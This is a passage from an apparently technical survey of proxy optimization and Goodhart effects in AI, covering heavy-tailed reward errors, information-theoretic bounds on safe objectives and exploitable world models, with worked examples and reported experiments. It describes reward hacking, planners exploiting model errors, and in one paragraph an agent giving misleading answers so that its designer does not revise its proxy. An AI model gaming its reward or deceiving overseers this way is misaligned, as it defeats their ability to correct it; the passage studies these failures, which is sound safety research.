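Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails when the rewards are heavy-tailed. Some policy then has an expected proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The construction moves a little probability onto extremely high scores. Suppose the base model's rewards follow the power law in the first table:

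- Raise the probability of answers that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. The expected reward goes up by about 15, and the KL divergence is about 0.15.
- Alternatively, raise the probability of answers that score above 100,000 from one in 10¹⁵ to 0.01%. The expected reward again goes up by about 15, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0024.

The more extreme the exploit, the less often the model needs to use it, and the smaller the penalty. In the second case the model behaves as before 99.99% of the time, so the expected value of the true objective barely changes if that objective is light-tailed. If the rewards had been normal with variance 1, a KL divergence of 0.0024 could have raised the expected reward by at most 0.07.

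This theorem doesn't require goal and error to be independent, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training dynamics determine whether training produces one, and that a policy with a large KL divergence and a high true value may score just as well.

A different penalty can close the loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergence, which weighs large changes in probability much more heavily. Its order-2 version is the logarithm of 1 + χ², where χ² is the measure Laidlaw and colleagues used in their guarantee. This version is about 11.5 and 16 for the two exploits above, so the more extreme one now incurs the larger penalty. The paper proves that, for a broad class of heavy tails, limiting this kind of divergence also limits how far the expected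 proxy reward can rise.

An experiment tested the idea on a small language model, with rewards made artificially heavy-tailed by raising their absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the sign. A stronger reward model, which the language model never trained on, stood in for the true objective. As training moved the language model further from its base model, the scores given by the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties.

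Raising the rewards to a power doesn't change how the answers rank, so best-of-n would have picked the same answers before and after. The heavier tail hurt because reinforcement learning responds to the size of a reward, and a few enormous rewards came to dominate the updates. The same proxy can therefore be safe for one optimizer and unsafe for another, which the simple model of a pool and a threshold can't show.

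### When the error depends on the goal

A heavy-tailed error isn't enough by itself to predict harm. In the threshold model, cubing the proxy scores in the normal example makes the error M³ − G heavy-tailed, but the top 1% are the same candidates as before, with the same average goal of 4.8. This doesn't contradict the theorem about heavy tails, because cubing also makes the error depend on the goal.

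Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence directly, and sort the outcomes into four kinds:

- **No Goodhart:** proxy and goal stay correlated among the survivors, and the average goal approaches its highest possible value.
- **Benign:** the correlation fades, but the average goal still approaches its highest possible value.
- **Weak:** the average goal stays below some level short of that.
- **Strong:** the average goal falls to its lowest possible value.

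"Strong" means a much worse outcome here than in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper, which required only a negative correlation among the top candidates. The power-law column above counts as strong under their definition but weak under the newer one.

| Tail of the goal | Tail of the error | Goal and error independent | Goal and error dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | Benign | Benign, if both are normal and the goal varies more |
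| Light | Heavy | Weak, and worse for heavier tails | Strong in one constructed example |
| Heavy | Light | No Goodhart | Not analysed |
| Heavy | Heavy | Depends on which tail is heavier | Not analysed |

When goal and error are jointly normal, the expected goal above a high threshold m is about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m,

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the 0.8m from before. A covariance of 1 lowers it to 0.71m, and a covariance of −1 raises it to m. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error. If it doesn't, a + c can be negative, and the goal then falls without limit despite the light tails. But in that case the proxy and the goal have a negative correlation in the whole pool, so a designer who checked would never have chosen the proxy.

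In the constructed example, the goal has an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and candidates with low goal values tend to have large errors. Optimizing the proxy drives the average goal value to zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is *lighter*. If the chance of an error above x shrinks like 1/x², candidates with proxy scores above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.0001. If it shrinks like 1/x⁴, the average is about 0.00000001.

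This reverses the usual lesson only because it compares the two errors at the same threshold. A threshold of 100 keeps about one candidate in ten thousand in the first case and one in a hundred million in the second. In both cases, the survivors' average goal value is roughly equal to the fraction that survives, so an optimizer that kept one candidate in a hundred million would get about the same average with either error. Which tail is worse therefore depends on whether one measures optimization pressure by the threshold or by the fraction kept.

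Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues mention a light-tailed error that averages zero at every value of the goal and still stops the goal from rising past a fixed level, because only mediocre candidates have noisy scores. If bad candidates have the noisy scores instead, selection can do harm, still without a heavy tail. Suppose the goal is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is exactly right except for candidates whose goal is between −2 and −1, which get normal errors with variance 4. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.80, and the top 3% of candidates have an average goal of 1.6. But at the top one in 9,500, which is still quite modest selection pressure, the average is about −1.3, worse than choosing at random, because almost all the candidates that score so high are bad ones with lucky errors.

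### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues made the first measurements in 2024, on two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's on the chatbot's text looked roughly normally distributed, while Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to be worth exploiting. Using the best text it found 1% of the time would have raised the expected reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

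These were the tails of the *reward*, which suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that optimizing small reward models eventually lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that the errors depend on the goal.

Newer work mostly agrees that the tails are light. Zhang and colleagues describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) shows two sets of 5,000 scores from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with upper tails that closely match a normal curve. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports that tails ranged from light to heavy across 500 prompts given to the same system. But its scores are limited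 to between 0 and 1, and it uses "heavy" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum, which differs from the property in the theorems.

Estimates like these are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tails of toxicity scores for text from four language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make its tail much heavier, raising the tail index (a standard measure of heaviness) by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. All four models also appeared to have heavy tails, but the tails looked light once Zhou corrected for the toxicity scores' upper limit of 1. That mistake doesn't affect the 2024 measurements, since those rewards had no upper limit, but Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't check whether their estimates would change with a different cutoff for the tail.

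The most informative measurement so far comes from *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), which examines the scores of correct and wrong answers separately. The study used mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. It covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair, and six recent reward models scored every answer. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance.

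That combination can produce a rise followed by a fall even if both sets of scores are normal. With few samples, the higher average of the correct answers decides which one wins. With many, the wider spread of the wrong answers does. Yano and colleagues estimate that the wrong answers catch up at around

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

samples, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If correct answers average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, this gives about 90. In the real data, accuracy did sometimes rise and then fall as n grew, and in other settings it rose slowly or levelled off. This fits Kwa and colleagues' suspicion about dependence, and it means that finding a light tail in a reward model's scores overall, as most of the earlier studies did, doesn't settle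 whether strong selection will help.

Someone who wants to apply these theorems to a new kind of AI therefore has to know how its goals and errors vary together among the candidates it will consider. They can't get this from measurements on today's systems, even if the proxy stays the same. Starling's tail looked light on text from a chatbot and ambiguous on random text, and when Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to exploit a reward model under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier tail than a normal distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the tail of the error as unknowable for general-purpose AI and argues on that basis for a limit on optimization. Until someone builds the new kind of system and measures it, the tail is unknown, and the theorems are compatible with anything from steady improvement to disaster.

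## How much information a safe objective would need

The theorems about tails depend on errors that nobody can measure until a system exists. Marklund and colleagues avoid this problem by asking how many bits of information a designer would have to convey about what people want before a very capable agent could safely maximize the resulting proxy. Under their conditions, the number is usually enormous, and an agent whose proxy carries fewer bits performs, on average, below a threshold for catastrophe.

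### Outcomes, actions and bits

In the model, an agent chooses one policy and the world produces one **outcome**. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome might be the whole future record of requests, incoming data and test logs. The **environment** specifies how likely each outcome is under each policy. The designer doesn't know the environment when setting the objective, but the agent learns it completely. The true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The proxy gives every outcome a score, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected score.

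Both reward functions depend only on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives *consequentialist*, and contrast them with *deontological* objectives, which evaluate the agent's actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. An objective over outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. It also rewards any route to a high score, including ones the designer would have forbidden.

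The **mutual information** between the true reward and the proxy, written I(r\*; r̂), measures how many bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. If the agent builds its proxy from a fixed-length message from the designer, the message must be at least I(r\*; r̂) bits long. A person's choice between two answers, the usual form of feedback in RLHF, supplies at most one bit. A proxy that carries a billion bits would therefore require at least a billion such choices.

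### Why incompetence is safe in this model

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first, V₀, is the value of the best **uninformed policy**, one chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. They interpret it as the value of the world before anyone deploys an AI. The second, V̄, is the value of the best **uninformed reward function**. Here the agent knows the environment and optimizes competently, but its objective is unrelated to what anyone wants.

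Their example compares two humanoid robots. In the first, an untrained neural network controls the joints, so the robot falls over and lies there, changing little. The second is superintelligent and maximizes a score that an untrained network assigns to its camera images. It will do everything it can to produce high-scoring images. Because it can change almost anything and has no reason to keep what people value, the world that produces those images may look nothing like ours.

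Performance below the disaster threshold V† counts as catastrophic. The threshold can be anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximizes the best uninformed reward function. A malicious agent could do much worse than V̄, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The theorem thus doesn't prove that incompetent systems are safe, which is an assumption about the environment. The assumption is plausible for a coding agent that works on an energy grid, since random actions would rarely produce a code change that anyone would accept. It is less plausible for a system that already controls the valves of a chemical plant. Doing nothing would still count as an uninformed policy there, so V₀ could be high even if random actions were dangerous.

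The second baseline has a bigger problem, because it assumes an answer to something sceptics dispute, namely how bad it would be for a capable agent to pursue an arbitrary goal. If such agents usually left people alone, V̄ would be close to V₀ and there would be little or no room for a threshold between them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, drop this baseline for much the same reason, saying that its validity relies on "nonobvious facts about the environment". They replace the two baselines with:

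- **Baseline value**, what happens if nobody deploys an agent.
- **Orthogonal value**, the value of a course of events that has the simplest possible description and is unrelated to what the designer wants. In the computer game Minecraft, this might mean filling every cell of the world with a random block, which would almost never produce a city.

The drop from baseline to orthogonal value then serves as a scale for losses. In a toy grid world from the paper, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from the improvements they would still make. An agent that achieved 3.9 would leave them with half of the baseline value. Under the assumptions of the theorem below, orthogonal value equals V̄, because every outcome chosen without reference to the true reward has the same expected value. The new definition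 matters when someone applies the theorem to a real environment.

### The bound

The theorem also needs a measure of how much control the agent might have. An outcome's **attainability** is the highest probability that any policy can give it, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 makes two assumptions:

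- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another.
- The set of results the agent could bring about carries no information about the true reward.

If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2),

where D(a‖b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence between two weighted coins.

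The two factors are like those in sending someone to book dinner in a town where nearly every restaurant is shut. The pickier you are, the more bits it takes to describe a restaurant you'd like. You also have to describe a great many restaurants, because any one of them will probably be closed. The KL factor reflects how picky you are, and 1/p reflects the length of the list.

For a worked example, suppose every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and one in 10,000 is worth 1. The agent can bring about any given outcome either with certainty or not at all, and the chance that it can is one in a billion. Doing nothing usually leaves people with a good outcome, so V₀ is 0.9, and the designer sets the threshold at 0.5. (Doing nothing can work this well, although good outcomes are rare, because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. The theorem allows for this.)

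Then V̄ is 0.0001, σ̄ is about 0.01, and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.0051. The KL factor is about 2.8 bits, and multiplying it by a billion gives 2.8 billion bits. That would fit on a memory stick, but if the designer collected it through pairwise choices, at least 2.8 billion choices would be needed. A designer who conveyed only a million bits could expect a true value of at most 0.008, so falling far short of the bound is nearly as bad as conveying nothing.

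| Share of outcomes that are good | Chance that a given outcome is attainable | Bits needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 9.5 billion |

The size of the bound depends almost entirely on how attainable outcomes are. Making outcomes a million times less attainable raises the bound by a factor of a million, while making good outcomes a hundred million times rarer raises it by a factor of about 3.4.

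Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for their coding agent. They write that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL factor depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of each outcome's description. If half of all terabyte-long records were safe, one bit would narrow the choice to the safe ones. If V̄ + σ̄/2 is at least a millionth, the KL factor can't exceed 20 bits, however long the records are.

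### Whether generalization rescues the designer

Human values violate the assumption that rewards are independent. Someone who dislikes a blackout on Tuesday will dislike one on Wednesday, and the instruction "no blackouts" covers more possible futures than anyone could list. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem for outcomes that fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards for different groups are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable *group*.

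They argue that this hardly helps. That is true if the outcomes in a group are all attainable or all unattainable together, because the group is then exactly as hard to attain as each of its members, and the bound doesn't change. But if each group contains a billion outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a billion, the agent can reach at least one member of a given group with probability 0.63, and the bound in the worked example falls from 2.8 billion bits to fewer than five.

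Real cases probably fall between these extremes. The exact log of a year without blackouts depends on the weather and on thousands of customers, so hardly any particular log is attainable, but some log without blackouts may well be. Different versions of a drug that cures a disease without side effects might be either all attainable or all unattainable, because they depend on the same chemistry. The theorem gives a huge number only if the designer's broad categories are hard to attain, and Marklund and colleagues do not measure whether they are.

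Cross and colleagues reach a similarly pessimistic result without counting bits. In one of their models, the world has finitely many states, each valued from 0 to 1, and training guarantees only that the agent's values differ from human values on at most a fraction β of the states. If people consider no state perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic. In their example, a railway junction has four possible settings, and the agent values three correctly but gives the top value of 1 to the fourth, which causes a crash. The proxy has more room for error if people consider some states perfect. In a world of a million states, a thousand of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least 1,001 states.

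Like the result on tradeoff proxies, this one shows only that bad proxies exist. The bound from Marklund and colleagues covers every way of constructing a proxy with a given number of bits, so it is a stronger result about what a designer should expect. But it applies to an average over possible environments and preferences, so a particular designer could be lucky.

### Limiting the agent by the right amount

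A weaker optimizer can do better with the same poor proxy. Marklund and colleagues show this by starting from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and letting the agent depart from it at a cost. The agent maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting distribution),

so λ measures optimization pressure. Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that however few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero for which the agent's expected true reward is higher than V₀.

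An invented case shows how this can happen. There are a million and one policies that nobody can tell apart in advance. Half a million have a true value of 0.5 and a proxy score of 0. Another half a million have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 1. The remaining policy is an exploit with a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 10.

| Optimization pressure λ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
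|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 0.550 | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.536 | 0.265 | 0.005 |

Light optimization pressure makes the better half of the ordinary policies more likely, while the exploit stays too rare to matter. Under stronger pressure, the exploit dominates. In this example, the gain before the peak is small and the loss after it is nearly total, so a designer unsure which λ to use would do well to choose a low one.

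The abstract says that constraining capabilities the right amount "yields valuable outcomes", which is more than Theorem 3 establishes. The theorem guarantees some improvement over V₀ but doesn't specify how much, and its proof uses a proxy specially built by scaling down the true reward and adding random noise. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right λ. It also requires several uninformed policies to tie for best in advance and sometimes turn out differently, so it doesn't apply if doing nothing is uniquely the best uninformed policy. Cross and colleagues also favour limiting optimization pressure, for example with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one.

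### What the premises exclude

The objective covers only outcomes, and any outcome the designer names may be out of reach, so the designer needs a contingency plan. A policy is never out of reach in this sense. "Do nothing" is an instruction about actions that carries no information about the true reward, and it still guarantees V₀. The weakness of instructions about actions is that the designer has to know which actions are good. Training a system to imitate people is one way to supply that knowledge.

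The theorem also assumes an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the proxy exactly. Marklund and colleagues claim in their abstract that the results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", but a pipeline can produce an objective without producing an agent that maximizes it. They concede in their conclusion that developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy a system with frozen parameters, which doesn't explicitly optimize an objective over outcomes. Such a system might still behave as if it did, and they leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work.

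In practice, the most important premise is that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward, so it can reflect what the designer wants, plus noise, but nothing about what this particular world makes possible. A designer who watches the agent's behaviour and revises the proxy breaks this premise, because behaviour depends on the environment. The agent in the worked example could propose outcomes it knew it could attain, and the designer could accept or reject each one. Since one in 10,000 is good, the designer would need to give about 10,000 yes-or-no answers on average, instead of supplying at least 2.8 billion bits. The designer would no longer need the contingency plan, because the agent would never propose a restaurant that is shut.

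Marklund and colleagues' theory covers an objective that the designer specifies once, before the agent learns about the environment. They call this restriction "clearly not optimal" and list three ways to improve on it: the designer can give feedback on what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the agent can learn what people want from the environment itself. They don't prove that any of these prevents catastrophe.

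They could reply that revision helps only if it comes in time. An outcome in their model is the entire future, so a designer can't watch a bad one unfold and then try again. The designer has to base corrections on proposals or early warnings, as with the updated proxies in the resource model. An agent that maximizes its current proxy may have a reason to give misleading answers if honest ones would lead the designer to change that proxy.

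Another possible reply is that developers mostly revise a proxy after watching a system in tests, where it has fewer options than it will have after release. Their revisions may therefore not account for the options it gains later. If the theorem's other assumptions still held, it would apply again to whatever the tests had left unknown, with attainability averaged over the environments that were still possible. The bound would shrink to the extent that the tests had revealed what the system could do after release.

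## When the imperfect proxy is a model of the world

Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that knows its environment perfectly but has a flawed objective. An agent can also have the right objective but need to learn how its environment works. It may plan with a **world model**, a learned model that predicts what each course of action would lead to. The agent adds up the rewards in each predicted future and carries out the course with the highest total. Many proposals for a successor paradigm rely on such planning. The proxy is then this total, the *predicted* return, which can be wrong even if the reward function is exactly right.

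Suppose the cleaning robot's reward function matches its owner's original values, which are 2.5 for the attic and bedroom together and 3 for the kitchen. The battery again lasts for only one of these two plans, and the kitchen is at the bottom of a polished wooden staircase. The robot learned its world model in a house with carpeted stairs, so the model overestimates the chance of getting down safely.

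| Plan | Chance of success in the model | Predicted return | Real chance of success | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic and bedroom | 100% | 2.5 | 100% | 2.5 |
| Take the stairs and clean the kitchen | 90% | 2.7 | 50% | 1.5 |

The robot takes the stairs, and its owner gets 1 less on average than under the better plan. As before, the owner ends up worse off than at the start only for some starting points.

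Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this robot, because it compares two reward functions in one environment, while the robot has one reward function and two environments, the real one and the predicted one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether the result still holds. It defines two transition models, which give the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, as **exploitable** if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ with

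J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π),

where T and T′ are the transition models and everything else about the task stays the same. The table contains such a pair.

An inaccurate model isn't always exploitable. If the robot's model halved every plan's real chance of success, it would predict 1.25 for the attic and bedroom and 0.75 for the kitchen. Both numbers are badly wrong, but they rank the plans correctly. The terms "equivalent" and "trivial" apply to models as well as to reward functions.

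### Why the old proof doesn't carry over

The earlier mixing argument, for policies that can remember a coin toss, works for models just as it did for reward functions.

The argument for stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, fails here because it relied on return being linear in the reward. If one owner values the kitchen at 2 and another at 4, a plan's return at the average value of 3 is the average of its returns for the two owners. But return isn't linear in the transition model. Suppose the robot has to get down two staircases. In one model it always falls, so the plan succeeds 0% of the time, and in another it never falls, so the plan succeeds 100% of the time. In a model halfway between them, it has a 50% chance of falling on each staircase, so the plan succeeds 25% of the time, which is less than the 50% average for the two models.

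In the shopping comparison, a second reward function is a second price list for the same basket. A second transition model keeps the prices but changes the basket, because the same policy visits different states. The old proof plotted each policy as a single point and drew the contours of both returns through it as straight lines. With two transition models, each policy has two sets of visit counts, and no single plot makes both sets of contours straight.

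Redescribing the wrong model as a wrong reward function doesn't help either. The paper shows that if two models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, some wrong reward function would misorder the same pair in the real environment. But this construction assumes that such a pair exists, so it can't prove that one does.

The new proof works directly with the action probabilities. Consider a machine that earns 1 unit per step until it breaks for good. At each step an agent presses one of two buttons. The green button is harmless, and the red one breaks the machine 1% of the time. If the agent presses red with probability q and the discount factor is 0.9, its expected return is

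1/(0.1 + 0.009q).

In any finite Markov decision process, return is a ratio of polynomials like this one, which mathematicians call a **rational function**. The proof compares the gradients of the two returns, meaning the directions in which small changes to the action probabilities raise each return fastest:

1. Suppose that at some policy the gradients point in different directions. Then some small change raises one return and lowers the other. Taking a tiny step forwards and a tiny step backwards along that change gives a backwards pair.
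2. The only way to avoid this is for the gradients to point in the same direction at every policy in the open set, apart from points where one of them vanishes.
3. Rational functions are rigid, in that their behaviour in a small region determines their behaviour everywhere. If the gradients agree throughout the open set, they also agree at every policy that gives each action some chance.
4. Among those policies, the ones with the same return in the first model form a single connected region. Moving through it never changes the first return, so it never changes the second either. The second return therefore depends only on the first and rises with it, which means that the two models are equivalent.

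### What carries over and what doesn't

Two non-trivial transition models are therefore exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless the models are equivalent. This remains true if the set includes only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, as with reward functions. The theorem about reward functions is a special case. The title *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves out the exceptions, but a model learned from data will rarely be exactly equivalent to the real world.

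For finite sets of policies, however, the earlier guarantee that some non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy is unhackable has no counterpart for transition models. In the paper's counterexample, an agent moves between two rooms and is equally likely to start in either. Each room has a right action, which earns 1, and a wrong action, which earns nothing. One policy always takes the right action, another always takes the wrong one, and a third takes the right action only in the first room. However the agent moves between the rooms, the first policy earns the most and the second the least. All transition models therefore rank the three policies identically, so no model can be unexploitable without being equivalent.

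The counterexample is harmless, although the abstract introduces this result with "Unfortunately", because no error in the model could mislead anyone choosing among those three policies. In other finite sets, such as the robot's two plans, a wrong model can mislead. The paper gives no simple condition that separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones and says one is unlikely to exist.

This is a useful test for anyone who wants to apply today's theorems to a successor paradigm. Someone who assumed that the 2022 results of Skalse and colleagues also covered errors in world models would have been right about large sets of policies and wrong about finite ones. The two sets of definitions look almost identical, so comparing them wouldn't have shown which result would carry over. That took a new proof, which still assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that can observe the current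 state. The proof also establishes only a misordering, which need not lead to a net loss.

### How far ahead it is safe to plan

The paper also offers a more forgiving definition. Two models are **ε-exploitable** if they prefer different policies from some pair, each by more than ε. Whether this can happen depends on how far ahead the agent plans, because small errors in prediction build up. The **effective horizon**, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, so a discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10. Let every reward be between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. Theorem 2 shows that the models are not ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is at most

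H(ε, δ) = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If ε is 1 and the model is never wrong about more than 1% of the probability, the safe horizon H is ½ × (2 + √400) = 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps would require a model a hundred times as accurate.

The machine with two buttons shows what can happen beyond the safe horizon. Suppose the model swaps the buttons' effects, predicting that red is harmless and green breaks the machine 1% of the time. Its predicted probabilities are then off by only one percentage point at any step, but a planner that uses it always presses red.

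| Effective horizon | Predicted return for red | Real return for red | Real return for pressing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 66.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 167 |

Always pressing green would actually earn as much as the model predicts for red. At a horizon of 11, the mistake reduces the planner's return by 1 unit, which is exactly the tolerance. At a horizon of 100, the planner loses about half of the possible return and does clearly worse than an agent that presses buttons at random.

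The formula builds on a result in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024). They track how much the real and predicted probabilities of being in each state still overlap. When the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step, the overlap is at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps, which is 90% after 11 steps and 37% after 100. Older versions of the bound added up the misplaced probability without capping the total at 100%, so at long horizons they allowed errors larger than the highest possible return.

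Calling this horizon "safe" slightly overstates the guarantee. The definition counts a reversal only when the two policies' returns differ by more than ε in both models, so with ε at 1, a planner could choose a policy that is better by 0.5 in its model but actually worse by 1.5. Lobel and Parr give a more useful guarantee here. The policy that is best in the model falls short of the actual best policy by at most twice the largest error in any policy's predicted return. At a horizon of 11 with 1% errors, that is at most 2 units out of 11.

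Designers may struggle to use either guarantee, because δ is a worst case over every state and action. If a model is perfect except for one action whose result it gets completely wrong, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 1 + ε. The bound can also be far higher than the largest reversal that actually occurs. The paper compares the two in two exploitable pairs of models, for a simple family of policies and a highest possible return of 10. In one pair, δ was 0.64 and the largest reversal was 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. In the other, δ was higher, at 0.81, but the largest reversal was only 0.66.

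Where a world model's errors fall matters more than their total size. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) used a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal while irrelevant objects move around. They added errors to two world models so that their total prediction errors differed by only 1%. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time when nearly all the loss of accuracy was in irrelevant features, and 37% of the time when the errors mostly affected features it needed, such as its own position and the key's.

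Planning over a shorter horizon has its own cost. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, let a planner for robot-arm tasks use the simulator itself as a perfect world model, but only five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With a learned model and distant goals, looking all the way to the goal raised success from 23% to 47%, even though prediction errors had more time to build up. (These planners cut off the future after a fixed number of steps instead of discounting it, so the theorem's horizon doesn't translate directly.)

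### Planners that exploit their models

Researchers saw agents exploit world models well before anyone proved this theorem. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a game based on *Doom*. The agent practised entirely inside a learned model of the game, and its reward was the number of time steps it survived, as in the real game. With the model at its least random setting, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100. In the real game it averaged 193, about the same as the 210 steps of an agent acting at random. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing.

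Making the model more random lowered the agent's score inside it to 918 but raised its score in the real game to 1,092. The agent could no longer rely on tricks that depended on precise flaws in the model, so it had to learn to dodge. Adding still more randomness lowered both scores.

More recent experiments measure what happens as a planner searches for longer. A common search procedure, the **cross-entropy method**, generates a few hundred random action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, carried out the current plan after each round to see whether it worked. In a task where an agent has to pass through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted result kept improving through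 all 30 rounds of the standard search.

They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. These are falls from a peak, like the drops that Karwowski and colleagues counted, and not necessarily net losses.

The decline has much the same cause as in the theorems about tails. Stronger selection increasingly favours plans that the model is wrong about. In the wall task, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their real costs after 10 rounds, but only 44% did after 20. The predicted cost also separated working plans from failed ones hardly better than chance.

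Tian and colleagues traced the failures in the wall task to a mistake in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, while the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model's accuracy on ordinary data looked normal, but the search found plans with oversized actions that exploited the discrepancy. After they retrained the model on corrected positions, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 5%. Because the 52% was largely due to an error in one dataset, it is weak evidence of how often other planners will fail.

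An earlier study illustrates the danger of generalizing from a single task. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that planners that follow the model's gradients exploit its errors, while the cross-entropy method produced almost no gap between predicted and real results. They measured this in PointMaze, a maze task. Tian and colleagues also tested the cross-entropy method on PointMaze, with the same type of world model, and it lost none of the 50 problems it had solved. But the method's apparent robustness on PointMaze didn't extend to the wall task.

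A single model can even be informative about some plans and useless for others. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave a fixed world model sets of eight plans to rank for a four-legged robot in a simulated maze. The model's rankings of recorded movements correlated at 0.41 with the real results. For plans produced by a long search against the model's own predictions, the correlation was −0.03, no better than chance. Yet the plans it picked from the search results ended closer to their targets than the ones it picked from the recordings, with an average error of 24.3 against 30.1, because the search had produced better plans.

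Training inside a flawed model can bring large gains if the designers limit how much the agent relies on it. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with a robot-control network that had learned from very few demonstrations and completed 40.5% of a set of simulated household tasks. They trained it by reinforcement learning inside a learned video model. Many practice runs began close to the critical moment of a task, so the predictions didn't have to stay accurate for long. Partway through, they updated the model with new recordings of the improved robot. Success rose to 69.5%. An earlier method that trained in a learned model without these precautions reached 50.9% with the same amount of real data, and it brought no improvement on the longest tasks.

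## What the record of observed gaming contains

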